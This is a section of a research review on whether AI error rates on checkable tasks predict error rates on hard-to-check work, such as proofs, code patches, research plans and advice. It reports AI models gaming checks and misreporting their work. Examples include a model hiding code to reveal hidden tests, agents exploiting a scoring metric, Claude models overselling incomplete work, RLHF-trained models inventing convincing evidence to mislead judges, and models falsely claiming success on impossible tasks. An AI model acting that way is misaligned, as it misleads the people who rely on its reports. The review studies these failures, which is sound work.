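For personal advice, the 2025 ELEPHANT study found that larger models were no less sycophantic. Three Llama models, two Mistral models and GPT-4o all had average sycophancy scores of 0.83 to 0.84, although the open models ranged from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.61. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the later stages of training matter more than size. They also found that the responses people preferred in training datasets were more validating and less direct than those people rejected. If so, a model could become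 much better at rejecting false theorems without giving franker personal advice.

Training against sycophancy in one subject may also reduce it in others. Anthropic built practice scenarios from the kinds of pushback that had led Claude to give sycophantic relationship advice, and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then tested the new models on the openings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship advice, and both new models also improved across the other kinds of personal guidance. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scenarios caused the improvement, because much else changed between the models. Even if they did, the improvement spread from one kind of personal advice to others, which are more alike than mathematics and advice.

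## The same models graded automatically and by experts

The correlations in section 3 compare a model's scores on different pieces of work. Researchers can also grade the same work twice, once with the automatic check a benchmark would use and once with experts in the field. This directly measures the error rate among accepted outputs (section 2), which is the share of work that passes the automatic check but is rejected by the experts.

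When experts reject work that passed an automatic check, the check may have been wrong, as when a test suite misses a bug. The experts may also have applied a standard the check didn't cover, as when a repair works but the code is too badly written for anyone to maintain. A company that only wants the bug fixed may not care how the code is written, so how much the gap between automatic and expert grades matters depends partly on what the work is for.

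### Answers and proofs in mathematics

Every answer on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it. The AIME is a qualifying round for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for full proofs. Experts mark each proof out of seven points.

In early 2025 the best models were getting most AIME questions right. Petrov and colleagues had experts grade leading models' proofs for that year's six olympiad problems soon after the problems came out. Their paper, *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points and every other model earned less than 5%.

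Much of that difference may arise because olympiad problems are far harder than AIME questions, for people too. Later in 2025, many of the same researchers made a better-controlled comparison with the *Open Proof Corpus*, a collection of more than 5,000 model-written proofs marked by human judges. Some of the problems also had a final answer, so the researchers could compare how often a model got the answer right with how often its whole proof was correct. The second rate was lower by about 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and nearly 30% for OpenAI's o3.

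A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, such as working out the first few cases, spotting a pattern and assuming it continues. Checking only the final answer doesn't reveal this. Because the drop from answer scores to proof scores differs so much between models, two models with the same answer score could differ considerably in how often their proofs are sound.

The gap then narrowed quickly. In July 2025, human graders gave experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind 35 of the 42 points each at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models have since proved famous open conjectures (section 7). Models can also now write many proofs in a formal language that a computer can check line by line, so these proofs no longer need an expert marker. Few other fields have an equivalent, and none exists for checking a research strategy.

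### Patches that pass the tests

In software, the automatic check is usually a suite of tests, and the experts are a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into its code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared tests with expert review in August 2025. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working as an agent that could run commands and edit files by itself. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, and 1.3 hours on average.

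The agent's patches passed the maintainers' hidden tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR then reviewed 15 patches by hand and found that all of them needed substantial further work before the project could merge them, including the four that had passed every test.

| Fault found by reviewers | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
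| Core function wrong or missing | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

One of the four passing patches had a fault in its core function, so the tests gave the wrong result. The other faults were in things the tests don't cover. For example, one of the 18 tasks was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji in half. Its 26 test cases check the function's output on ordinary letters, Hindi, Chinese and emoji, but they can't show whether the agent documented the function properly.

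Faults outside the core function were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in patches that failed. If that held in a larger sample, a company could learn a lot from a test result about whether the code works, but almost nothing about whether its engineers could maintain it.

With only four patches, a reviewer would reject all of them about 6% of the time even if half of all passing patches were fit to merge. METR's staff reviewed the patches instead of the maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards than most software. METR also chose tasks with many tests, which may be more clearly defined than ordinary tasks. A rejected patch can still save time. METR estimated that the passing patches needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time a maintainer had spent on the whole task.

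METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a later note on whether maintainers would merge patches that pass the SWE-bench tests. Maintainers rejected half of these patches for poor code quality and for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). At that rate, a model that scores 80% on the benchmark would write acceptable patches for about 40% of the problems. Maintainers also reject many patches written by people, so a fair comparison needs a human baseline.

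An average rejection rate of 50% doesn't show whether maintainers reject the same share of every model's passing patches. If they do, the ranking of models stays the same after their review, and a 10-point improvement on the tests means a five-point increase in acceptable patches. But if they reject 30% of one model's passing patches and 60% of another's, the tests could rank the two models in the wrong order.

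METR suspects that this gap helps explain why experienced developers in an earlier trial worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. The *Progress Report* suggests that more recent models speed developers up, although the trial has become harder to interpret because some developers, expecting AI to make the work faster, declined to take part or left out tasks. The apparent speedup is weak evidence that the gap has narrowed, since developers could also save time with patches that still need repair.

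Automatic checks can also become less reliable as models find more ways around them. In METR's 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. An automatic score would have counted every successful cheat as correct work. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same setup.

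### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR is best known for measuring models' time horizons. It times human experts on a set of software tasks, records which tasks each model completes, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time the experts needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that curve gives a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, and a larger share of shorter ones. Frontier models' horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's 2026 revision of the measure.

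On November 20, 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Doubling every 3.6 months makes the horizon ten times as long after a year, compared with a little over three times as long when it doubles every seven months.

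Outside analysts have found the growth rate more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

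Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

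In a 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR points out that the tasks behind these horizons are self-contained and that none involves a conversation with a person. This is another difference from much professional work, where a week usually includes questions to colleagues and changes of plan.

For the November update, METR added open-ended tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

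In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, alongside a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Training speed can be measured, but the quality of an argument is a matter of human opinion, so a low score for rating arguments can reflect disagreement among the raters (section 3) as well as the model's poor judgement.

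The ratings for evaluation design are some evidence that improvement on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that only experts can mark. While models' horizons on checkable software tasks grew severalfold, the best rating for evaluation design rose from clearly below the bar to just above it. But nobody can convert a tenfold longer horizon into steps on that rating scale, so growth in horizons can't be used to predict future ratings. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are also estimates, and METR has few judgement tasks. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

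METR had seen a similar contrast within one model. In 2026, it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR describes only one such task, which is too little to estimate an error rate.

In its 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR called the model a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, but only "on verifiable tasks". METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could edit this summary before METR approved the final text.

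### Success rates inside AI companies

AI companies also measure how often agents succeed at the tasks their own researchers give them. These tasks are closer than benchmarks to the work a company wants done, though the company decides what counts as success. OpenAI published such figures in *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which EconoTimes summarizes in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

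| Research work at OpenAI | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours, March | 23% |
| Tasks of two to four hours, October | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours, March | 13% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours, October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems, August to October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users, August to October | 25% |

The hours are OpenAI's estimates of how long a person would need. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the growth since March doesn't measure capability alone. The success rate would rise even with the same model if researchers learned which tasks agents handle well and assigned more of those, while the success rate would understate the improvement if they assigned harder tasks.

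The difference in success rates between monitoring and coding doesn't simply follow from whether the work can be checked. Agents failed at three quarters of the tasks that involved code for running models, even though engineers can at least partly check such code by seeing whether it works and measuring its speed. Monitoring may be harder to grade, because a problem the agent overlooks may never be discovered. The 79% success rate for monitoring could therefore include some undetected failures, which would make the true rate lower.

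OpenAI also found that its models do worse on the tasks employees assign than on the easier, verifiable tasks in METR's original suite, according to Faisal. People still do much of the work that is hardest to grade. OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described agents that carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, while people set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Success rates on delegated tasks are therefore little evidence of how well agents would perform if they set the priorities.

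In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and company work. Naam compared task lengths at an 80% success rate, a stricter requirement than METR's usual 50%. According to Faisal, Naam estimated that the longest tasks agents can complete this reliably are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long.

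Naam's comparison uses estimates of those longer horizons, converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (section 3), rather than direct measurements by METR. The conversion adds errors of its own. Some of the companies' tasks may also be impossible for any agent to complete, an objection that Naam discusses. Even a modest share of such tasks would greatly shorten an 80% horizon.

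Suppose 15% of requests fail regardless of length, because the instructions are unclear or the agent lacks access to a file. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent must succeed on 94% of the others. On the kind of curve METR fits, if raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% makes the horizon five times shorter, raising it from 80% to 94% makes it five times shorter again. If 20% of requests failed this way, the agent would not reach 80% at any task length.

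Impossible requests on that scale would explain a fivefold difference but not a 33-fold one. Some of the rest is probably due to the messiness of real work, as Naam argues, and some may come from the conversion. A company that used METR's chart to predict its agents' success rate would be far too optimistic, though the agents might still rank in the same order as on the chart.

### Work that looks better than it is

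Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research (see section 1) gives one user's account of models overselling their work. Greenblatt mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on large tasks that ran for a long time without supervision. The models would skip the parts they were most likely to get wrong and then present a long list of achievements. These problems were worse outside ordinary software engineering and on tasks that a program can't easily check.

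Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment on language models and test some variations. The model often left out substantial parts without mentioning it. Models that do this usually admit it when Greenblatt asks directly whether they followed all the instructions. Greenblatt thinks models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work is hard to check.

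If that is right, overselling raises the false acceptance rate most where checking is already hard. Users would then accept more errors in research than in coding even if the model's error rate were the same in both, as in section 2's example of bug fixes and research advice.

Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped Greenblatt with fairly simple cases. In harder cases, the reviewer sometimes accepted a misleading write-up, even when Greenblatt had instructed it to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Runs that involved cheating could get higher ratings while achieving less, so the ratings sometimes had surprisingly little to do with actual progress.

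Greenblatt says these observations come from unusual use. Someone who works closely with a model on routine programming would probably see these problems much less. Greenblatt also notes that many people, especially employees of AI companies, consider current models well aligned, and that Anthropic's published descriptions of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 give a more favorable impression than these observations do. Some users told Greenblatt that OpenAI's Codex oversells less but is less competent on loosely specified work.

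Overselling is also hard to distinguish from lack of ability. A model may omit a difficult experiment to hide a failure, or because it lost track of the instruction. Greenblatt accepts that many of the examples are ambiguous, but thinks the main cause is training that rewards work for looking complete when graders can't check it properly.

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that, within a year, the specific problems would be greatly reduced on tasks equally difficult relative to the models' abilities, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. But Greenblatt expected similar behavior to persist on work that is very hard to check, where experts often disagree and a quick human review doesn't help. If these predictions are right, improvement on work where people can notice the problem would be a poor guide to improvement on work where they can't.

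### Why the gap exists

Models could make more errors on less checkable tasks because checking helps them while they work, because the less checkable tasks are harder, or because developers have trained them more on checkable tasks. Whether error rates on checkable tasks predict error rates on less checkable ones depends on which of these explanations hold.

Checking could help even if a model were equally skilled at everything. Suppose an agent gets 60% of its first attempts right in both programming and research planning. In programming, it runs the tests, sees which attempts failed and fixes half of them, so it finishes with 80% right. In planning, it has no tests to run and stays at 60%. The remedy would be better feedback on its plans.

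Alternatively, designing a useful evaluation may simply be harder than fixing a bug, or require more original ideas. If so, a model should do equally badly on checkable tasks that are as difficult and require as much originality. A developer could then use those tasks to predict the error rate on planning, provided that someone could judge which tasks are comparable.

The standard explanation, according to *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, is that automatic checks give models the most practice on checkable tasks during training (section 1). Some researchers conclude that research taste, the ability to choose promising problems, will improve slowly, because the only real test of a research idea is its effect years later. They doubt that grades from other models or human preferences can replace that test.

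These causes are hard to separate because tasks that are easy to check also tend to be familiar and well represented in training. For example, METR has speculated that agents do better on a newer set of coding tasks called MirrorCode than on its older suite. This could be because each MirrorCode task has a precise specification that an agent can check its work against, or because AI companies may already train on similar tasks.

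A June 2026 analysis of METR's time-horizon tasks tried to separate such causes and found almost nothing. The researcher had GPT-5.4 enter each task's environment and rate the task on about 25 yes-or-no features, including whether an agent could easily check its own score, whether the task resembled common training material, and whether it required new ideas. The researcher compared four models' actual success rates with the rates that METR's curves predict from human completion times. If checkability matters, models should do better than predicted on tasks where an agent can check its own score.

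The researcher had named three features, or combinations of features, in advance as the most promising. All three had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. Among the other features, only whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and that effect was barely significant and on only one of the measures.

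The researcher still believes models are unusually strong on some kinds of task and gives several reasons to doubt the null result, mainly that METR's suite contains only software tasks that a program can grade. So the ratings could distinguish tasks where an agent can see its score while working from tasks where it can't, but not gradable tasks from ungradable ones. This is like looking for the effect of height on basketball skill among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

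Errors in the data could also have hidden a real effect. The researcher spot-checked only some of GPT-5.4's ratings, and a yes-or-no answer is a crude way to record how much originality a task requires. The human completion times are imprecise too. METR scores a run as zero if the model cheats, even if it could have solved the task honestly. The confidence intervals were wide, so the analysis is compatible with a moderate effect of checkability, but it is evidence against the idea that being able to check one's score accounts for most of the differences between tasks in METR's suite.

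OpenAI's figures also suggest that agents can do badly even at tasks where the results can be checked. Their success rate at writing code that runs models, which is checkable, was 25%, perhaps because this code is difficult or differs from the programming tasks models have practiced most.

Evidence from checkable tasks that developers have neglected would better support the training explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures, which mostly cover mathematics and programming, after developers began to train models for extended reasoning. It finds no such acceleration on WeirdML, a test in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. A program can score WeirdML results, so lack of checkability can't explain the difference. Epoch suggests that recent training may not have focused on WeirdML's format, in which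 models have no external tools. However, Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML data from before the change in training, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

The rapid progress on proofs in 2025 also fits the training explanation. Models became much better at written proofs while these were still hard to mark automatically, and Google DeepMind had trained its olympiad model partly on theorem-proving data. Developers can evidently improve models at some tasks without a perfect automatic check. But experts agree on what makes a proof correct, so human graders can provide a reliable training signal for proofs that they couldn't provide for a research strategy.

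METR's August 2025 study raised the same possibility for software. Its agent had made partial progress on documentation and code quality, and METR thought these might be improving as fast as core functionality, but from a lower starting point. The gap between test results and expert review could close if language models can grade such work well enough to train on. But if they share the blind spots Greenblatt describes in AI reviewers, training on their grades would reward work that looks good to a reviewer, and scores could rise without the error rate falling.

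## Experiments that train on checkable work and test on harder work

Experiments can isolate how training on checkable work affects a model's performance on other work. Comparisons between existing models can't, because the tasks also differ in difficulty, familiarity and much else. Researchers take hard tasks with known answers and keep those answers out of the training. The model learns from easier tasks, or from unreliable answers to the hard ones, and the researchers then mark its work on the hard tasks against the known answers. The hard tasks are stand-ins for uncheckable work (section 1), because the model is trained as if nobody could check them.

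### Easy questions in training, hard questions in the test

When training on easy tasks also improves a model on hard ones, researchers call it easy-to-hard generalization. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured it mostly with Llama-2-70b, a 2023 model from Meta. They recorded the model's accuracy on hard questions without training (*U*), after training on hard questions (*H*) and after training on easy questions (*E*). The "supervision gap recovered" is

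(*E* − *U*) / (*H* − *U*).

Suppose a model gets 50% of college science questions right without training, 60% after training on college questions and 58% after training on high-school questions. Training on high-school questions then produces an 8-point gain, which is 80% of the 10-point gain from training on college questions.

In the experiments, easier examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. This held for several definitions of "hard", including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. The share recovered fell as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

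Training on easy questions sometimes worked better than training on hard ones, because people make fewer mistakes when they write the answers to easy questions. When 10% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones had wrong labels, training on the easy questions gave higher accuracy on the hard test. This matters in practice because specialists can be wrong on as many as 40% of difficult physics questions.

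These results concern improvement, the third meaning of "predict" in section 1. The models' accuracy still fell as questions got harder on every measure of difficulty, so the results don't show that error rates match across difficulty levels. The training sets were small, with at most 160 questions in the main comparisons and often just ten examples in the prompt. Hase and colleagues infer that the easy questions drew out knowledge the model already had. If so, the result applies only to hard tasks the model can already do.

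*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tried the same idea on competition mathematics problems with five difficulty levels. The researchers treated levels 1–3 as easy and hid the solutions to levels 4 and 5. A 34-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions from all five levels got 35.4% of a mixed test right, and one trained to imitate only easy solutions got 32.2%.

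They then trained a second model to evaluate solutions, again using only easy problems. The evaluator scored many attempted solutions to each test problem, and the final answer was chosen by a vote weighted by these scores. With 1,024 attempts per problem, accuracy reached 52.5%. Models trained on the same easy levels reached at most 46.0% with an unweighted vote over 256 attempts. Some of the difference may come from the extra attempts, but the evaluator evidently still helped on problems harder than any it was trained on.

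This is some support for Christiano's view that checking is easier than producing (section 2). However, Sun and colleagues judged the evaluator mainly by how much it improved the final answers, which does not show how often it accepted a wrong solution. The hard and easy problems were also similar in form, with a short final answer and steps that follow from each other.

### A less favorable replication

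Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They used the answers of thousands of models to estimate how hard each question is for AI, with a formula much like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (section 3). They divided each of six benchmarks into ten groups by difficulty, then trained each of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group and tested it on the other nine.

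Training on one group of questions helped most on groups of similar difficulty and helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, the model sometimes did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest tenth of questions did well on the next few groups but poorly on the harder half. On one set of school science questions, training on any group barely affected performance on the others.

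The two studies disagree partly because they define "hard" differently. Human measures of difficulty were mostly poor predictors of difficulty for models. The strongest correlation, between answer length and model difficulty on one mathematics benchmark, was 0.56, and many were near zero or negative. The "hard" questions that Hase and colleagues used could therefore have included many that were easy for the model. The training methods also differed. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned every parameter of instruction-tuned models, often on little more than a hundred questions, and such narrow training can itself harm performance. But that alone wouldn't explain why the losses grew with the gap in difficulty between training and test questions.

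Both kinds of difficulty matter for uncheckable work, because whether people can mark an answer depends on how hard the task is for people, while the model's error rate depends on how hard it is for the model. Writing a five-year research strategy could be anywhere from easy to hard for the model, and as with the Epoch index, nobody can measure that difficulty without marked answers.

Two experiments from 2026 help explain the mixed results. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* used on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model corrects them. Training on grade-school problems and training on very hard ones both produced large gains, with final average scores within two points of each other. A varied mix of problems generally did better than either. However, the teacher could guide the student on every problem, and no such teacher exists for work that no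 current model can do.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method except plain imitation of solutions improved performance on the larger problems, though accuracy still fell as the problems grew. Transferring a procedure from one representation to another was harder, and practice on code did not transfer without a specially designed sequence of training data. Research advice differs from bug fixes in form as well as difficulty, so transfer between representations seems the closer comparison.

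### Weak supervisors and strong students

A developer could instead train on the hard tasks themselves, using whatever imperfect labels people can provide. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI paper, put a small model in the place of the fallible human. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. A copy of the large model trained on correct labels served as the ceiling. Their measure is

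performance gap recovered (PGR) = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6, and the student's error rate is 28%. But PGR is also 0.6 if the three accuracies are 90%, 93% and 95%, and the student's error rate is then only 7%. So to predict the student's error rate on a new task from a PGR measured on another, one also needs to know the supervisor's and the ceiling model's accuracy on the new task.

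Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, by amounts that depended heavily on the task. On 22 language tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. Training that also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when student and supervisor were closer in ability.

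The worst results came from predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. A company that extrapolated from the language tasks would have expected them to recover several times as much. Of the tasks in the paper, this one most resembles judging open-ended work. But preferences are noisy and partly a matter of taste, so the poor result doesn't prove that all judgement transfers badly.

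A student can outperform its supervisor when it is already capable of the task and needs the labels only to learn which task to perform. It can also learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Students much more capable than their supervisors often improved at first, then got worse as they fitted the faulty labels more closely. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct answers, which a developer training on uncheckable work would not have.

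Later theoretical work also finds limits to training on weak labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's accuracy and calibration that depend on the supervisor's, and also warns against training for too long. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, a student trained on weak labels does not converge on the correct answers. Adding more labels averages out the supervisor's random errors but not its consistent ones.

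Other researchers have extended the method. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) applied it to interactive tasks, where an agent takes a series of actions, and students again consistently outperformed their supervisors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer, so that the model isn't trained on weak labels for those questions. A classifier trained only on school science questions worked to some degree on reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics. As with calibration in section 4, the ability to predict what a model can answer seems to carry over between subjects, but imperfectly.

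### AI agents that search for better methods

In 2026, Anthropic used AI agents to improve weak-to-strong training. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the tools to run experiments and share findings. The student model had 4 billion parameters and the supervisor had 0.5 billion, and the main task was again to predict which chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

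The methods did not work equally well on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in judging mathematical answers and 0.47 in judging code. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made performance on code worse. That method relied on the student's initial guesses, which were much less accurate for code. The researchers also tried one method, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the small models, in the production training of Claude Sonnet 4. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one simple way of getting the model's initial judgements, so a better version might work.

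The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. They could therefore keep whatever raised the score, which nobody could do on uncheckable work. They also exploited the test. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the student always choose it, ignoring the supervisor. In coding, one ran the programs to find out whether they worked. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions prevented such exploits only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

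Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to evaluate work that is hard to check, such as research plans. But if researchers had gone straight from applying the second-best method to chat and mathematics to applying it to research plans, they would have had no scores to reveal a failure like the one on code.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a follow-up experiment in which agents devised training against ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted while largely preserving general ability. Anthropic cautions that even its broader evaluations are only proxies for misbehavior in real use, and that the experiment did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training. A fall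 in measured sycophancy is encouraging, but the benchmarks don't measure how much sycophancy remains in advice that nobody can check.

### Training on what people approve of

In the weak-to-strong experiments above that train on fixed labels, the student can copy its supervisor's errors but can't influence them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward depends on what the model writes. The usual method is to train a reward model to predict people's judgements, then reward the main model for outputs the reward model rates highly. The main model can earn more reward by being right more often, or by being more convincing when it is wrong.

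*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study also led by Jiaxin Wen, measured which of these happens on two kinds of task with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Human judges had three minutes to decide whether each reading answer was correct and ten minutes for each program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, so few judges could have read one in full. The reading judges were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the code judges were students with Python experience. Judges earned more for correct decisions.

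These judges did not supply the rewards in training. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, and another on judgments from people who evaluated similar arguments without a time limit. For code, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because their judges mostly relied on a few simple tests. The reward's correlation with the judges' decisions was 0.59, close to the correlation between different judges' decisions (0.63).

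After training, the judges approved more of the models' work, but its correctness barely changed.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Judges' overall error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

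The false acceptance rates cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't simply reflect a change in which questions it failed. In the middle row, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result. The judges used the full three minutes on reading questions before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the judges became less accurate, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people didn't cause the result either.

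Training made the models' errors harder to catch. In the reading task, the trained models invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. In programming, they wrote more tangled code, which led judges to rely on tests instead of following the logic. One trained model's faulty program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full tests. The untrained model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full tests but failed the judge's first one.

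This result is the most damaging to the case for extrapolating from approval. A developer who saw approval rise by 14 points would have concluded that the model was making far fewer errors, when it was making about as many as before. Measuring the judges' false acceptance rate before training would not have prevented this mistake, because training changed that rate too. The correction for fallible checkers in section 2 requires the false acceptance rate for the current model, which nobody can measure on uncheckable work.

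The experiment is limited because the models had only 7 billion parameters, the judges had little time and no AI help, and each task had one training run per reward. A reviewer who could spend a day on each program would catch more errors. Wen and colleagues also tested a method that detects faulty programs from a model's internal activity. The original version had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but even an improved version did little better than chance on the models in this experiment. Success at detecting deliberately trained deception is therefore poor evidence that a method will catch errors that ordinary training has made persuasive.

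Later models still misrepresent their work, most of all on tasks they can't do. Bowkis and colleagues cite company evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures don't show whether training for human approval causes the behavior, because models are also trained against automatic checks that they can cheat. But a model has no honest way to earn the reward on an impossible task, and the same may be nearly true of the hardest uncheckable work.

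### Training on correctness

Wen and colleagues also ran the training with correctness as the reward. The model earned the reward on the reading task only for the right answer, and in programming only if the program passed every test. Under this training, which is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, correctness rose, and false acceptance rose much less than under the other rewards. The same models and training method could produce real improvement, so the failure under the other rewards came largely from the rewards.

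The control run also gives a small example of what happens to qualities the check doesn't cover. On the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, and the arguments were generally unconvincing. Judges often marked themselves unsure, and approval rose only slightly or fell. So the gain in correctness did not bring better explanations, though users need a convincing explanation when they can't check the answer. In programming, by contrast, judges became more confident and better calibrated.

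The planning experiment described earlier gives more favorable evidence. Training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that developers often use with automatic checks, transferred better than the other training methods, both to larger problems and across representations. But all the test problems had checkable answers.

In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives one of two well-known explanations for why AI improves faster on checkable tasks. He argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could write down the rules for it. Now the best predictor is whether a program can verify the result, because a model can then practice. Progress on other tasks has to come from imitation or from generalization, which he treats as a matter of luck. He lists creative and strategic work among the tasks that lag.

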